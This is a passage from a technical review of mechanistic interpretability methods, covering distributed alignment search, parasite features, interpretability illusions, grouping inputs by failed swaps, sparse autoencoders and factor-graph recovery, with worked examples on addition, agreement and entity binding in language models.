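"Gap" is the smallest distance between a hidden state and a steering threshold, "max" is how far the hidden states reach along the steering direction, and "spread" is the largest difference within a class along the discriminating direction. The third condition ensures that a suitable write strength exists, where write strength is the amount of s the map adds per unit of d. It must be large enough to move every state across a threshold when the classes differ, but small enough that ordinary variation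 within a class changes nothing. If d lies between 0.85 and 1.15 for women, and between −1.15 and −0.85 for men, the gap is 0.5, the spread is 0.3 and δ_disc can be 0.8. Any strength between 0.94 and 1.67 then works, and the map above uses 1.

As the last row of the table shows, the theorem also needs an assumption missing from this list, that the network and the algorithm give the same answers on ordinary runs. The proof shows that a swap within a class doesn't change the network's output, but that output matches the algorithm's only if the two matched before the swap. They match for addition but not for the gender task, so an experiment on the gender task can only test whether swaps push the verb in the predicted direction.

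A rotation is harder to fool because it has to read and write along the same direction and cannot amplify what it reads. At 45 degrees, s moves by half the difference in d. In the example it goes from −1 to 0, which is short of the threshold. If the gender neuron were −2 and +2 instead, s would reach 1 and the network would output "are". The version of the theorem for rotations accordingly requires δ_disc > max + δ_steer, and it limits the variation within a class along both directions. (The preprint builds this rotation from the difference of the two directions, which pushes the output the wrong way. Their sum works.)

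### Gender controls the verb, and a carry appears

The experiments used the "rotation+linear" map, which adds a linear step on two coordinates to an ordinary rotation. The team swapped the first of those coordinates and compared the result with a one-coordinate rotation.

For the gender task, the team trained the maps on 400 sentence pairs in Pythia-1B and tested them on 50 new pairs. They made the swap at the last token of the subject. Because many verbs can follow the subject, they measured how much a swap raised the odds of the intended verb form relative to the other form. Rotation+linear maps made the subject's gender strongly control the verb's number in many layers, while rotations did so less consistently. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation+linear map multiplied the odds by about 17 and the best rotation by about 8.

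In GPT-2 Medium the two were about equal, at roughly 12 and 13. The team leaves open whether the rotation had found a parasite feature there. But plain DAS made gender control verb number in a model where there is no reason for them to be connected, so a researcher can't dismiss the problem just because the published analysis used rotations.

The other experiment tested the carry variable that Mueller and colleagues had proposed for addition. For example, copying the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change Llama-3.1-8B's answer from 91 to 81. The team trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000 others. Rotations again failed to locate the carry. The swaps worked when the team added the 2-by-2 linear step, with the best results at layer 20.

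Many analysts would have written this up as a discovery. The candidate was plausible, the map was linear and the test pairs were new.

### Four checks on a fit

The easiest check is to train the same kind of map on a candidate algorithm that cannot be right. The team kept the carry as the variable but trained maps to shift the answer by each number from 1 to 9. With a shift of 3, for example, the swap above should turn 91 into 88. Every map reached at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth three, so success with a shift of ten is almost no evidence that the network computes a carry.

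A second absurd candidate algorithm judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" by whether the noun was about food or entertainment. The team trained a map to make Llama's judgement depend on that distinction. On test sentences with nouns and adjectives that were absent from training, swaps between the two kinds of noun multiplied the odds of the intended judgement by about 37. Testing on unseen names had exposed the false match for an untrained Pythia model, but testing on new vocabulary did not expose this one.

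When an absurd candidate passes, the score is uninformative for that kind of map, though the sensible candidate could still be true. When the absurd candidate fails, the same kind of map may still have matched a different false candidate. The absurd candidate should therefore resemble the sensible one as closely as possible, with the same inputs and a similar change in the output.

The team then swept the learned plane by setting the hidden state to evenly spaced points in its two coordinates, using a random prompt as the base each time, and recorded how the output changed. For both the gender task and the carry, the two classes of prompt separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. The prompts lay in a region where the output did not change. The small example above has the same pattern, since men and women differ only in d and the verb depends only on s.

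This is direct evidence that the swap moves hidden states somewhere the class difference alone would not take them. The positions of the prompts matter more than the exact right angle, because a map that stretches the plane also changes its angles. A variable with eight or sixteen coordinates is also harder to plot.

The third check, ablation, removes the plane from the hidden state and then runs the rest of the network as usual. Llama answered 99.1% of the sums correctly before the removal and 98.8% after. Removing random planes from the same layer left accuracy at 99.12% on average over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13 points. About 45% of two-digit sums involve a carry, so if the model relied on a carry stored only in this plane, removing the plane should have lowered accuracy by far more than 0.3 points.

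A small drop is inconclusive because later layers can compensate for a missing part and the network may contain a second copy elsewhere. A large drop doesn't show that a fit reflects the network's own computation either, because the plane of a parasite feature contains a steering direction that the network may depend on for something else. The check can't be used for the gender task because the network has no ability to lose.

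Finally, the researcher can run the same procedure on a variable that the network is known to use. In Pythia-1B, the team trained a rotation+linear map on ordinary agreement, where the subject's number controls the verb's. At the best layer, swaps multiplied the odds by about 74. In the sweep, singular and plural prompts already lay inside the regions that produced their own verb forms. This comparison counters the suspicion that the map or the plot always produces crossed diagonals.

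The comparison needs an intermediate variable that has been established beyond reasonable doubt. The one available here comes from a different model and task than the carry, and nobody has established one as firmly for addition in Llama.

### Where addition runs into both limits

The analysis included a carry variable because people learn to add by carrying. Mueller and colleagues warned that the models may contain no such variable. The results of a search restricted to rotations were consistent with that warning, but a slightly less restricted map then produced a high score that seemed to contradict it. The list of candidate algorithms included no other method of adding, so the researcher had no alternative to compare with the carry.

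Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe an alternative in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models add by turning the circles, as one adds hours on a clock. For 27 + 64, the circle of period 10 makes seven tenths of a turn, then another four tenths, ending one tenth past the start, at the digit 1. The circle of period 100 ends at 91.

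No step in this procedure checks whether the ones digits add up to more than nine. To lower a sum by 10, the procedure turns the period-100 circle back by a tenth of a turn and moves a little along the line. The other circles stay where they are, because 10 is a multiple of their periods, 2, 5 and 10. If this account is right, a direction for "ten less" can exist without any carry to control it, and removing a supposed carry should do little harm. Both predictions fit the results from layer 20.

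The evidence for the helix is strongest in GPT-J, another of the three models. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's hidden state with the nearest point on the fitted helix, they recovered almost as much of the effect on the answer as with the real hidden state. As their own version of the absurd candidate, they fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, and it had no such effect. Feucht and colleagues found periodic features in Llama that support a similar account. If Llama adds ordinary sums at layer 18, as it does in their month questions, a carry at layer 20 would come too late to help.

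The question is still open, though. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that hidden states leading to the same digit form distinct layers according to the incoming carry. So some models contain information about the carry. It may be only the discriminating half of a parasite feature, or it may be a real carry in a form that nobody has isolated.

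### The earlier dispute over illusions

Researchers had already argued about a narrower version of this problem. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a network whose three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x) for an input x, and whose output is 2·h2 + h3. The first unit is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, because it is always zero but would change the output if something activated it. The third carries x to the output.

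Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. A swap along the direction halfway between the first two units turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped the third unit. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. To test for it, they proposed removing the part of the learned direction that the next weights ignore and repeating the swap. If the effect mostly disappears, it came from the disconnected part.

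They applied the test to GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, looking for where the model represents the order of the two names. One search covered the activations inside layer 8's feed-forward block, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The other covered the whole hidden state after that layer. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

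| What the swap replaces | Feed-forward block | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The direction in the block looks like an illusion, but the one in the hidden state doesn't. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test also rejects the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees produces the output. Without the part of that unit's direction that the output weights ignore, the swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8. Real representations will usually overlap with directions that later weights ignore, so they consider the overlap ordinary geometry and the word "illusion" wrong.

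Wu and colleagues also pointed out that swaps in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they counted as a failure to find anything. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rejected that design because a direction can pass such a test just by reproducing the answer it was trained to produce.

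The reply is right that overlap with ignored directions proves nothing. It is less convincing on the feed-forward block. Several components often contribute to one answer, as Makelov and colleagues argued, so shifting almost half of the preference is a real effect even if the answer rarely flips. And swapping the whole block had slightly the opposite effect. (Geiger signed the reply and is also a co-author of the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*.)

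*Parasite Features* treats these illusions as a special case and avoids the reply's strongest point. Its discriminating direction may encode something the network uses for another task, so later weights need not ignore it, and its steering direction need not be dormant. The paper objects that the map joins two causally unrelated things, such as gender and verb number. The difficulty is then showing that two directions in a network are unrelated, which the paper does not formally define. It accepts either of two signs as sufficient: the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, or moving along one leaves the other's decision boundary where it was. Grammar supplies the first sign for gender and number, but the case for the carry has to rest on the checks.

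Comparing a partial swap with a full swap has become a check in its own right. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a hidden state add up to the effect of swapping all of it. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole state only when swapping the remaining parts moves the output in the opposite direction. This happens in the toy network, where swapping along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4 and swapping along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, so the two effects cancel in a full swap.

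On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as a full swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to the cross-entropy training loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. A full swap needs no training, so researchers can always report it. But exceeding it doesn't prove that a variable is false, since even the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine has a larger effect than the full swap in the table.

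### States the network does not normally reach

Swaps mix parts of two hidden states, and the mixture may be a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found this divergence from natural states with DAS and two other common kinds of intervention. Some of the divergence is harmless because it doesn't affect later layers. But it undermines a claim about the network's own mechanism when it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs.

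In one example, a hidden unit computes max(0, x1 + x2 − x3 − x4), and the network outputs class A when the total over three such units is positive. The unit is zero for every natural input of either class. To turn a class B input into class A, the researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the state (0, 0, 1, 0). In the resulting state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), this unit is 0.5 and the other two are zero. The network outputs class A as hoped, but entirely because of a unit that plays no part in classifying natural class A inputs.

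Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a second term to the DAS loss. This term pulls each mixed state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. On the price-range task, a small weight on the term lowered the divergence without lowering IIA. They warn that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

Distance from natural states is a poor way to detect false successes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) modified four language models to contain pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which successful swaps depended on these planted pathways. On a task with gendered pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than guessing at identifying those swaps. The false successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Training also led DAS to use the planted pathways. When it was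 trained on a model where the pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range, at least 81% of its successful swaps on the pronoun task relied mainly on that pathway.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later neurons. They forced these neurons to stay within the range seen on natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision survived. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on neurons outside that range. In Qwen2.5-7B, when DAS had to avoid the directions that normally carry the subject's number, about 30% of the successful swaps on subject–verb agreement relied on such neurons. The test became unreliable when every neuron in the planted pathway stayed within its normal range. The test can miss a parasite feature for a similar reason, because a swap from "man" to "woman" may put the hidden state where a plural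 subject would naturally have put it.

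## Using failed tests to find missing variables

Many analyses end with an IIA well above chance but well below 100%. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask how to interpret a score of 70%, which could mean that the analysis mostly succeeded or that the candidate is completely misleading.

Such a score can have at least three causes. The candidate algorithm may be wrong but still predict the right output for many swaps. It may be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Or the algorithm may be right but the map wrong, as when the researcher left H2 out of the map for the hand-built equality network. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, so a researcher has to look at which swaps failed.

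Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another (*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, 2021). They ran all one million swaps between pairs of 1,000 examples, then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the result the candidate algorithm predicted. Pîslar and colleagues considered this too rigid, because a single failed swap breaks up a set.

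### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li Puyin, Jiyuan Tan and colleagues turn the idea into a four-step method:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that failed swaps reflect on the explanation and not on the network's ability.
2. Find an alignment, using DAS or another method. If the IIA is near 100%, the candidate may already be adequate. If it is near chance, the alignment is probably uninformative. Anything in between is worth investigating.
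3. Test every pair of inputs, link the pairs that swap consistently, and extract densely linked groups.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The links in step 3 form a graph with one point per input. Two inputs are linked if, for every variable in the candidate, the network gives the predicted output when either input is the base and the other is the source. The density of a group is the share of its possible links that are present. At a density of 1, the candidate correctly predicts the result of every swap within the group.

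The team accepts any group with a density of at least 0.98, so that a few failures don't break up a large group. For example, a group of 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs, of which up to 24 may fail. Finding the largest such group exactly would take too long, so the search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most lines. It keeps adding whichever input leaves the density highest, and stops when any addition would lower the density below 0.98. The largest group found becomes the first "bucket". The search can then run again on the remaining inputs, up to a number of groups that the researcher sets, and the leftover inputs form the last bucket.

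Suppose a network answers True if "(o1 and o2) or o3" holds, where o1, o2 and o3 are each true or false. The candidate algorithm has a single variable, the output, but the map has found a direction that stores only o3. After a swap, the network combines o3 from the source with "o1 and o2" from the base, while the candidate predicts the source's output.

| Input | o1, o2, o3 | o1 and o2 | Output | Lines to |
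|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 3, 4, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, 4, 5 |

Nine of the fifteen possible lines between inputs are present. Inputs 1 to 4 form a complete group, and adding input 6 would lower the density to 0.8, so the search stops and leaves 5 and 6 as the other group. The groups differ in whether "o1 and o2" is true, which is the variable missing from the candidate. When "o1 and o2" is false, the output equals o3, so a direction that stores o3 can't be distinguished from one that stores the output.

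Inputs 2, 4 and 6 also form a complete group, and a search that starts from input 2 could end with that group. But all three have the output True, so no swap among them should change the output, and their agreement provides almost no evidence. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues therefore counted a set only if at least one swap within it should change the output. The 2026 method has no such requirement.

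### What the classifier reads

The classifier in step 4 shows whether the groups follow a rule that also holds for new inputs. It can use labels that a researcher writes by hand, such as the values of o1, o2 and o3, or features of the hidden state. The team used sparse autoencoders to get these features.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that re-expresses a hidden state x as a much longer list of features f, then rebuilds the hidden state from them:

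f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), and rebuilt x = W₂f + b₂

Training reduces the difference between x and its rebuilt version, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any one input. Researchers don't specify in advance what the features should mean, but work it out afterwards from the texts that activate each one. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as examples. They argue that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones, which suits a researcher who has a group of inputs but no name for what they share.

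However, the network may not use these features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze parts of some autoencoders at random values, or kept them close to random. On a test of how well single features match known concepts, these versions scored 0.69 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that adding classifiers based on such features to ordinary ones brought no consistent improvement. If a classifier predicts the groups well from these features, the hidden state contains information that separates the groups, but the individual features need not be steps in the network's algorithm.

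### Recovering a formula from its output

The team tried the method on GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model they had fine-tuned on the same formula. Each problem has six tokens, t0 to t5. The variable o1 is true when t2 and t4 differ, o2 when t0 and t5 differ, and o3 when t1 and t3 are the same. The model reached 99.7% accuracy. It learned only from answers, so it could have used either "(o1 and o2) or o3" or the equivalent "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)".

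The team deliberately started with a candidate that contained only the output. DAS with one coordinate located the output almost perfectly at the final token. It also found a weaker match at position 77 in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78. The team applied the grouping there and found that "o1 and o2" was false throughout one group and true throughout the other. IIA was high within each group and low between them, as in the six-input example. The score is also close to the 0.81 that a direction storing only o3 gives if o1, o2 and o3 are each true half the time.

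The team then added the variable "o1 and o2" to the candidate and searched for it. DAS located it almost perfectly at position 81 in layer 7, and less well at position 78 in layer 5. When the team grouped the inputs at the weaker site, o1 was always false in one group, so they split the variable into o1 and o2. Separate searches confirmed that o3 was at position 77 and o1 at position 78. Starting with only the output, the team had found the whole hierarchy in two passes, with o1 and o2 combining first and the result combining with o3.

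This result favours "(o1 and o2) or o3" over the equivalent formula "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)". When o3 is true, both intermediate variables in the second formula are true, so they can't be used to tell whether o1 and o2 both hold. A network that stored only those two variables would therefore fail many swaps of "o1 and o2". The paper reports DAS scores for the first formula's variables but not for "o1 or o3" and "o2 or o3". Reporting both sets would have allowed a more direct comparison.

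The prompt's layout also made the task easier than it sounds. Position 77 appears to be the comma after t3. GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right, so the hidden state there can't depend on t4 or t5, and the network can't compute o1 or o2 without them. Position 78 appears to be t4, where the network can compute o1 but not yet o2. A researcher could have predicted both splits from the prompt. The grouping found them without using the layout, which is encouraging, but other tasks may not have a layout that helps researchers check the result.

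### A position that works at the ends of a list

The next experiment used an entity binding task, in which a model must remember which things belong together. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The candidate algorithm has one variable, the position in the list of the statement that the question is about. According to this algorithm, the model works out the position and then looks up the answer there.

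The team swapped the entire hidden state at the last token in layer 15. This swap uses no learned map, so a badly trained map can't explain the failures. Among 512 prompts that the model answered correctly, only 24% of pairs had a line between them. The dense group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Questions about the fourth to ninth statements were mostly in the other group.

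A classifier that used only the statement's position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90% and a density of 81%. Density is lower because a line requires success in both directions. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features reached an IIA of 98% and a density of 97%. Position in the list therefore predicts well, but not fully, when the candidate works.

The team was reproducing a failure that Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025, *Mixing Mechanisms*) had found by plotting the results for each position in lists of 20. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour after a swap. They proposed that models also use a lexical mechanism, which searches for the statement containing the thing mentioned in the question, and a reflexive mechanism, which follows a pointer directly to the answer.

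They separated the three mechanisms using pairs of prompts on which each mechanism predicts a different answer. In one pair, the base list is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the source list, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves.

| What the swap carries over from the source | Answer on the base list |
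|---|---|
| The position "second" | Jam |
| The name "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing | Tea |

The model might also have answered "pie" because the swap copied the source's finished answer. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a source whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the base list. The model did not answer "cod" after the swap, which is consistent with the swap having carried over a pointer with nothing to point to. It did answer "cod" when they made the swap one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer.

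They then combined the mechanisms in one causal model, which gives every possible answer a score:

score of item i = position term, highest at the position carried over and falling off around it + lexical weight, if i belongs to the name carried over + reflexive weight, if i is the item pointed to

The researchers fitted the weights and the width of the position term to the results of swaps. The combined model's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's, where 1 means identical probabilities. A model using position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating all the items as equally likely.

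The grouping method would not have produced this model. It shows that the positional mechanism fails in the middle of the list, but not what the network does there instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to think of the other two mechanisms and design prompts that could distinguish them.

The starting candidate also fits some models much better than others. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) looked for the same three mechanisms in 22 models. Position was most common in all 13 models that encode word order the same way in every layer. In the nine models that vary the encoding between layers, as newer designs often do, one of the other two was most common. Among the answers that fitted any of the three, position's share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in Gemma-4 2B.

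### Groups that only share an answer

The third experiment was a search for a variable that stores the language people speak in a city. It used RAVEL (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for testing whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. If a swap transfers Tokyo's language to Paris, the model's output should give Japanese as the language people speak in Paris, but still place Paris in Europe. Huang and colleagues extended DAS by adding a loss term that penalises changes to the other attributes.

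The grouping team trained this version of DAS on layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out examples the IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs had a line. The search still found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. It put all the other cities in a third group, which had a very low IIA. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features reproduced the groups with 90% accuracy, although its most important features were only loosely related to the languages.

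The team concludes that the training kept language separate from the other attributes only by collapsing the representation of language itself. That seems right, but the 98% is much weaker evidence than it looks. The candidate predicts that a swap between two English-speaking cities will change nothing, so a map that swapped something irrelevant would score just as well. In the logic task, the group in which "o1 and o2" was false was more informative because it contained inputs with different outputs, so some swaps within it had to change the answer. The 14.3% may also come largely from pairs of cities that already share a language.

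The groups don't show why the swaps fail between languages. Huang and colleagues found that none of five supervised methods could separate a city's language from its country in Llama2-7B, an older model. Llama-3.1-8B may also have no separate variable for language, in which case the candidate is wrong. Or the variable may exist, but the added penalty may have pushed training away from it.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

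If a candidate algorithm works only for some inputs, a researcher can keep it for those and use another candidate for the rest. Pîslar and colleagues developed this approach with a GPT-2-small model that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. DAS could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, candidates with a partial sum such as X + Y fitted only some swaps, which suggests that the model is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

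A candidate whose only variable is the total scored 100% in every layer, but it doesn't describe how the model adds. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model and use it as a fallback. Their procedure assigns each of the other candidates as many inputs as it can explain at a chosen IIA, and the rest to the trivial model. They define the strength of the explanation as the share of inputs assigned to the other candidates. Requiring a higher IIA usually lowers the strength.

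On a second task of 64 logic problems, single candidates explained at most about half of the inputs when the required IIA was 100%. One combination of two candidates explained 75% and another explained 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, single candidates already explained all of the inputs, so combining them did not help.

The procedure selects inputs on which the swaps succeed, so high IIA within each set is guaranteed and only the size of the set is informative. It also produces lists of inputs rather than a rule, so to predict what the model will do with a new input, a researcher still has to find what the inputs on each list have in common. The grouping method uses its classifier for this.

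### What researchers still have to supply

The old circuit scores 50% on the equality network with the connections of X2 and X3 exchanged, but this average hides a pattern. The graph of the network's sixteen inputs consists of two groups of eight, with lines between all the inputs within each group and none between the groups. A researcher following the guideline in step 2 would probably give up on this alignment.

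| What is wrong | IIA | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate: it pairs up the wrong inputs | 50% | Eight inputs with X2 = X3, and eight with X2 ≠ X3 |
| The map: it assigns B1 to H1 and leaves out H2 | 69% | Twelve inputs, and the four with X1 = 0 and X2 = 1 |

The groups in the first row strongly suggest that X2 and X3 have swapped places, although a researcher still has to notice this. The second row shows the original network, where the candidate is right, but the groups are just as clean. A researcher who took them as evidence of a missing variable would add a special case for X1 = 0 and X2 = 1 that the network doesn't have. It is therefore worth trying other maps and more coordinates before changing the candidate. Here, adding H2 raises the IIA to 100%.

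The method makes researchers less dependent on a list of candidates, because they can start with a poor candidate and improve it. But they still choose the task and the starting candidate, and often supply the labels that describe the groups. In the logic task, the hand-written labels were o1, o2 and o3, the quantities the analysis was supposed to discover. The preprint acknowledges that the method depends on how the researcher interprets the task, and calls it "a structured program search". The preprint's experiments mostly use candidates with one variable. Saulus and colleagues study a different problem, learning a causal model with no starting candidate.

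When a wrong candidate gets a perfect score, researchers have no failed tests to guide a revision. Several algorithms can fit one network perfectly, and parasite features can give a false one a score close to 100%. In both cases, a line connects almost every pair of inputs, and the search returns one large group. This could have happened in the logic analysis, because the candidate whose only variable was the output was almost perfect at the final token. The team learned more only because they also examined a place where that candidate scored lower.

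## Deriving the algorithm from the network itself

Grouping inputs by failed swaps still has to start from a candidate algorithm, though it can be a poor one. Some researchers instead look first for structure in the network, such as a few parts that produce the behaviour or groups of units that act together, and then ask what that structure computes.

### Finding the parts before their meaning

Méloux and colleagues call the algorithm-first approach "what-then-where" and the reverse "where-then-what". In the second approach, the researcher looks for a circuit, a part of the network that leads from inputs to outputs and gives nearly the same answers as the whole. (These circuits are unrelated to the small logical circuits used as candidate algorithms.) The usual search intervenes on one component at a time and keeps those that affect the output most. Circuit error is the share of inputs on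 which the circuit and the full network disagree.

None of these steps requires a theory of the task. Researchers' expectations come back in at the next step, when they decide what each component does, often by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Circuit error can't test these descriptions because it doesn't depend on them. In their toy networks, Méloux and colleagues found several circuits with zero error and, for a single circuit, several consistent ways of assigning logic gates to its units. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that, for a task as broad as predicting the next word, the search for a circuit may mark the entire model as important.

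### Replacement parts that work differently

To make circuits easier to read, researchers often replace a layer with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder takes the layer's input and predicts its output using few active features. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) presents a small case in which a transcoder predicts the output correctly but uses a different mechanism from the layer's.

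The layer computes the absolute value of each input as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Trained on random inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that activates on p and outputs all of p, although the layer treats p like any other input. Training penalises active features, and using one memorised feature for p incurs a smaller penalty than using three ordinary ones.

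Suppose the memorised feature computes max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), writes the result to all three outputs, and is the only active feature near p. On p it gives (1, 1, 1), which is right. If x1 drops to 0.9, the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), while the layer gives (0.9, 1, 1). A researcher who read the algorithm off the transcoder would report a dependence between the inputs that the layer does not have.

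Olah largely removed the memorised feature by also penalising the transcoder when its outputs didn't respond to small input changes as the layer's did. The remaining features were slightly inaccurate, and a transcoder can partly avoid the penalty by using features that have large weights but barely activate. Olah presents the work as preliminary, and it covers one toy layer. Still, one example is enough to show that working without a candidate algorithm doesn't prevent a false match.

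### Reading variables from a connection matrix

Saulus and colleagues try to learn a whole causal model, including its variables, from measurements of the units. They assume that the pattern of connections has low rank, which roughly means that many units affect one another only through a few shared quantities, which they call factors. In the resulting factor graph, arrows run from units to factors and from factors to units, but never directly between two units.

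Let A be the connection matrix, with A_ij = 1 if unit i affects unit j. Q records which units send to each factor, and R records which units receive from it. The assumption is that a small number of factors can reproduce A by this rule:

A_ij = 1 if some factor k has Q_ik = 1 and R_jk = 1, otherwise A_ij = 0

This is a Boolean factorisation, because two routes between the same units count the same as one. The smallest number of factors that works is the Boolean rank of A.

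We can try this on the hand-built equality network with the connections of X2 and X3 exchanged, where the old circuit scored 50%. The connections from its first hidden layer to its second are:

| | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| H4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rows contain only two patterns, so two factors are enough. Z1 receives from H1 and H2 and sends to G1, G2 and G3. Z2 receives from H3 and H4 and sends to G1, G2 and G4. The second layer uses H1 and H2 only through their sum, so Z1 can be that sum, which now compares X1 with X3. Z2 compares X2 with X4 in the same way. These crossed comparisons were missing from the researcher's list, but they can be derived from the wiring.

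A matrix can also have several factorisations. Saulus and colleagues give an awkward example:

| | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One could give each sending unit its own factor that sends to two units, or give each receiving unit its own factor that receives from two units. Both versions need three factors, but the factors are different variables.

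To exclude such cases, Saulus and colleagues require every factor to have anchors: at least one unit that sends only to that factor, and at least one that receives only from it. In the equality network, H1 and H2 send only to Z1, and G3 receives only from Z1. G1 and G2 receive from both factors, which the condition allows. An anchor's entries in the matrix match its factor's connections, so row H1 shows everything Z1 sends to, and column G3 shows everything Z1 receives from. Saulus and colleagues prove that, apart from the numbering of the factors, at most one factorisation with the given number of factors can satisfy the condition. Neither version of the awkward example satisfies the condition.

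The anchors have to be individual units, which brings back some of the assumption that DAS was designed to avoid. In the "and" network with rotated inputs, both hidden units carry both inputs, so neither unit can anchor a single input. The result also depends on wiring that may be irrelevant to the task. With inputs of 0 and 1, the equality network works without G3 and G4. If we remove them, every remaining entry in the matrix is 1, so a single factor, H1 + H2 − H3 − H4, is enough. The factors then no longer include the two comparisons, even though swapping H1 and H2 still has exactly the effect that the algorithm with crossed comparisons predicts.

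### What the factors guarantee

Saulus and colleagues prove that if a factor graph generated the measurements, the factors form a causal abstraction of the units, meaning that clamping some units and then computing the factors gives the same values as making the corresponding change in the model of the factors.

This guarantee starts from interventions on units, whereas a DAS analysis sets one variable of the algorithm and leaves the others alone. To hold a factor at a fixed value by clamping units, a researcher generally has to clamp all the units that send to it. If one of those units also sends to a second factor, clamping it disturbs that factor too. The theorem correctly predicts the combined effect, but it doesn't guarantee that a researcher can control each factor separately.

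The values of a factor are also partly arbitrary, because any invertible recoding of them fits equally well if the later steps undo it. When each factor is a weighted sum of units and has the required anchors, only its scale and zero point are arbitrary.

### Simulations and divisibility by six

The researcher chooses the number of factors, and training then learns the connections and functions together. The learned model must predict each unit's activation from the factors, contain no loops, have anchors, and stay within a limit on the number of connections.

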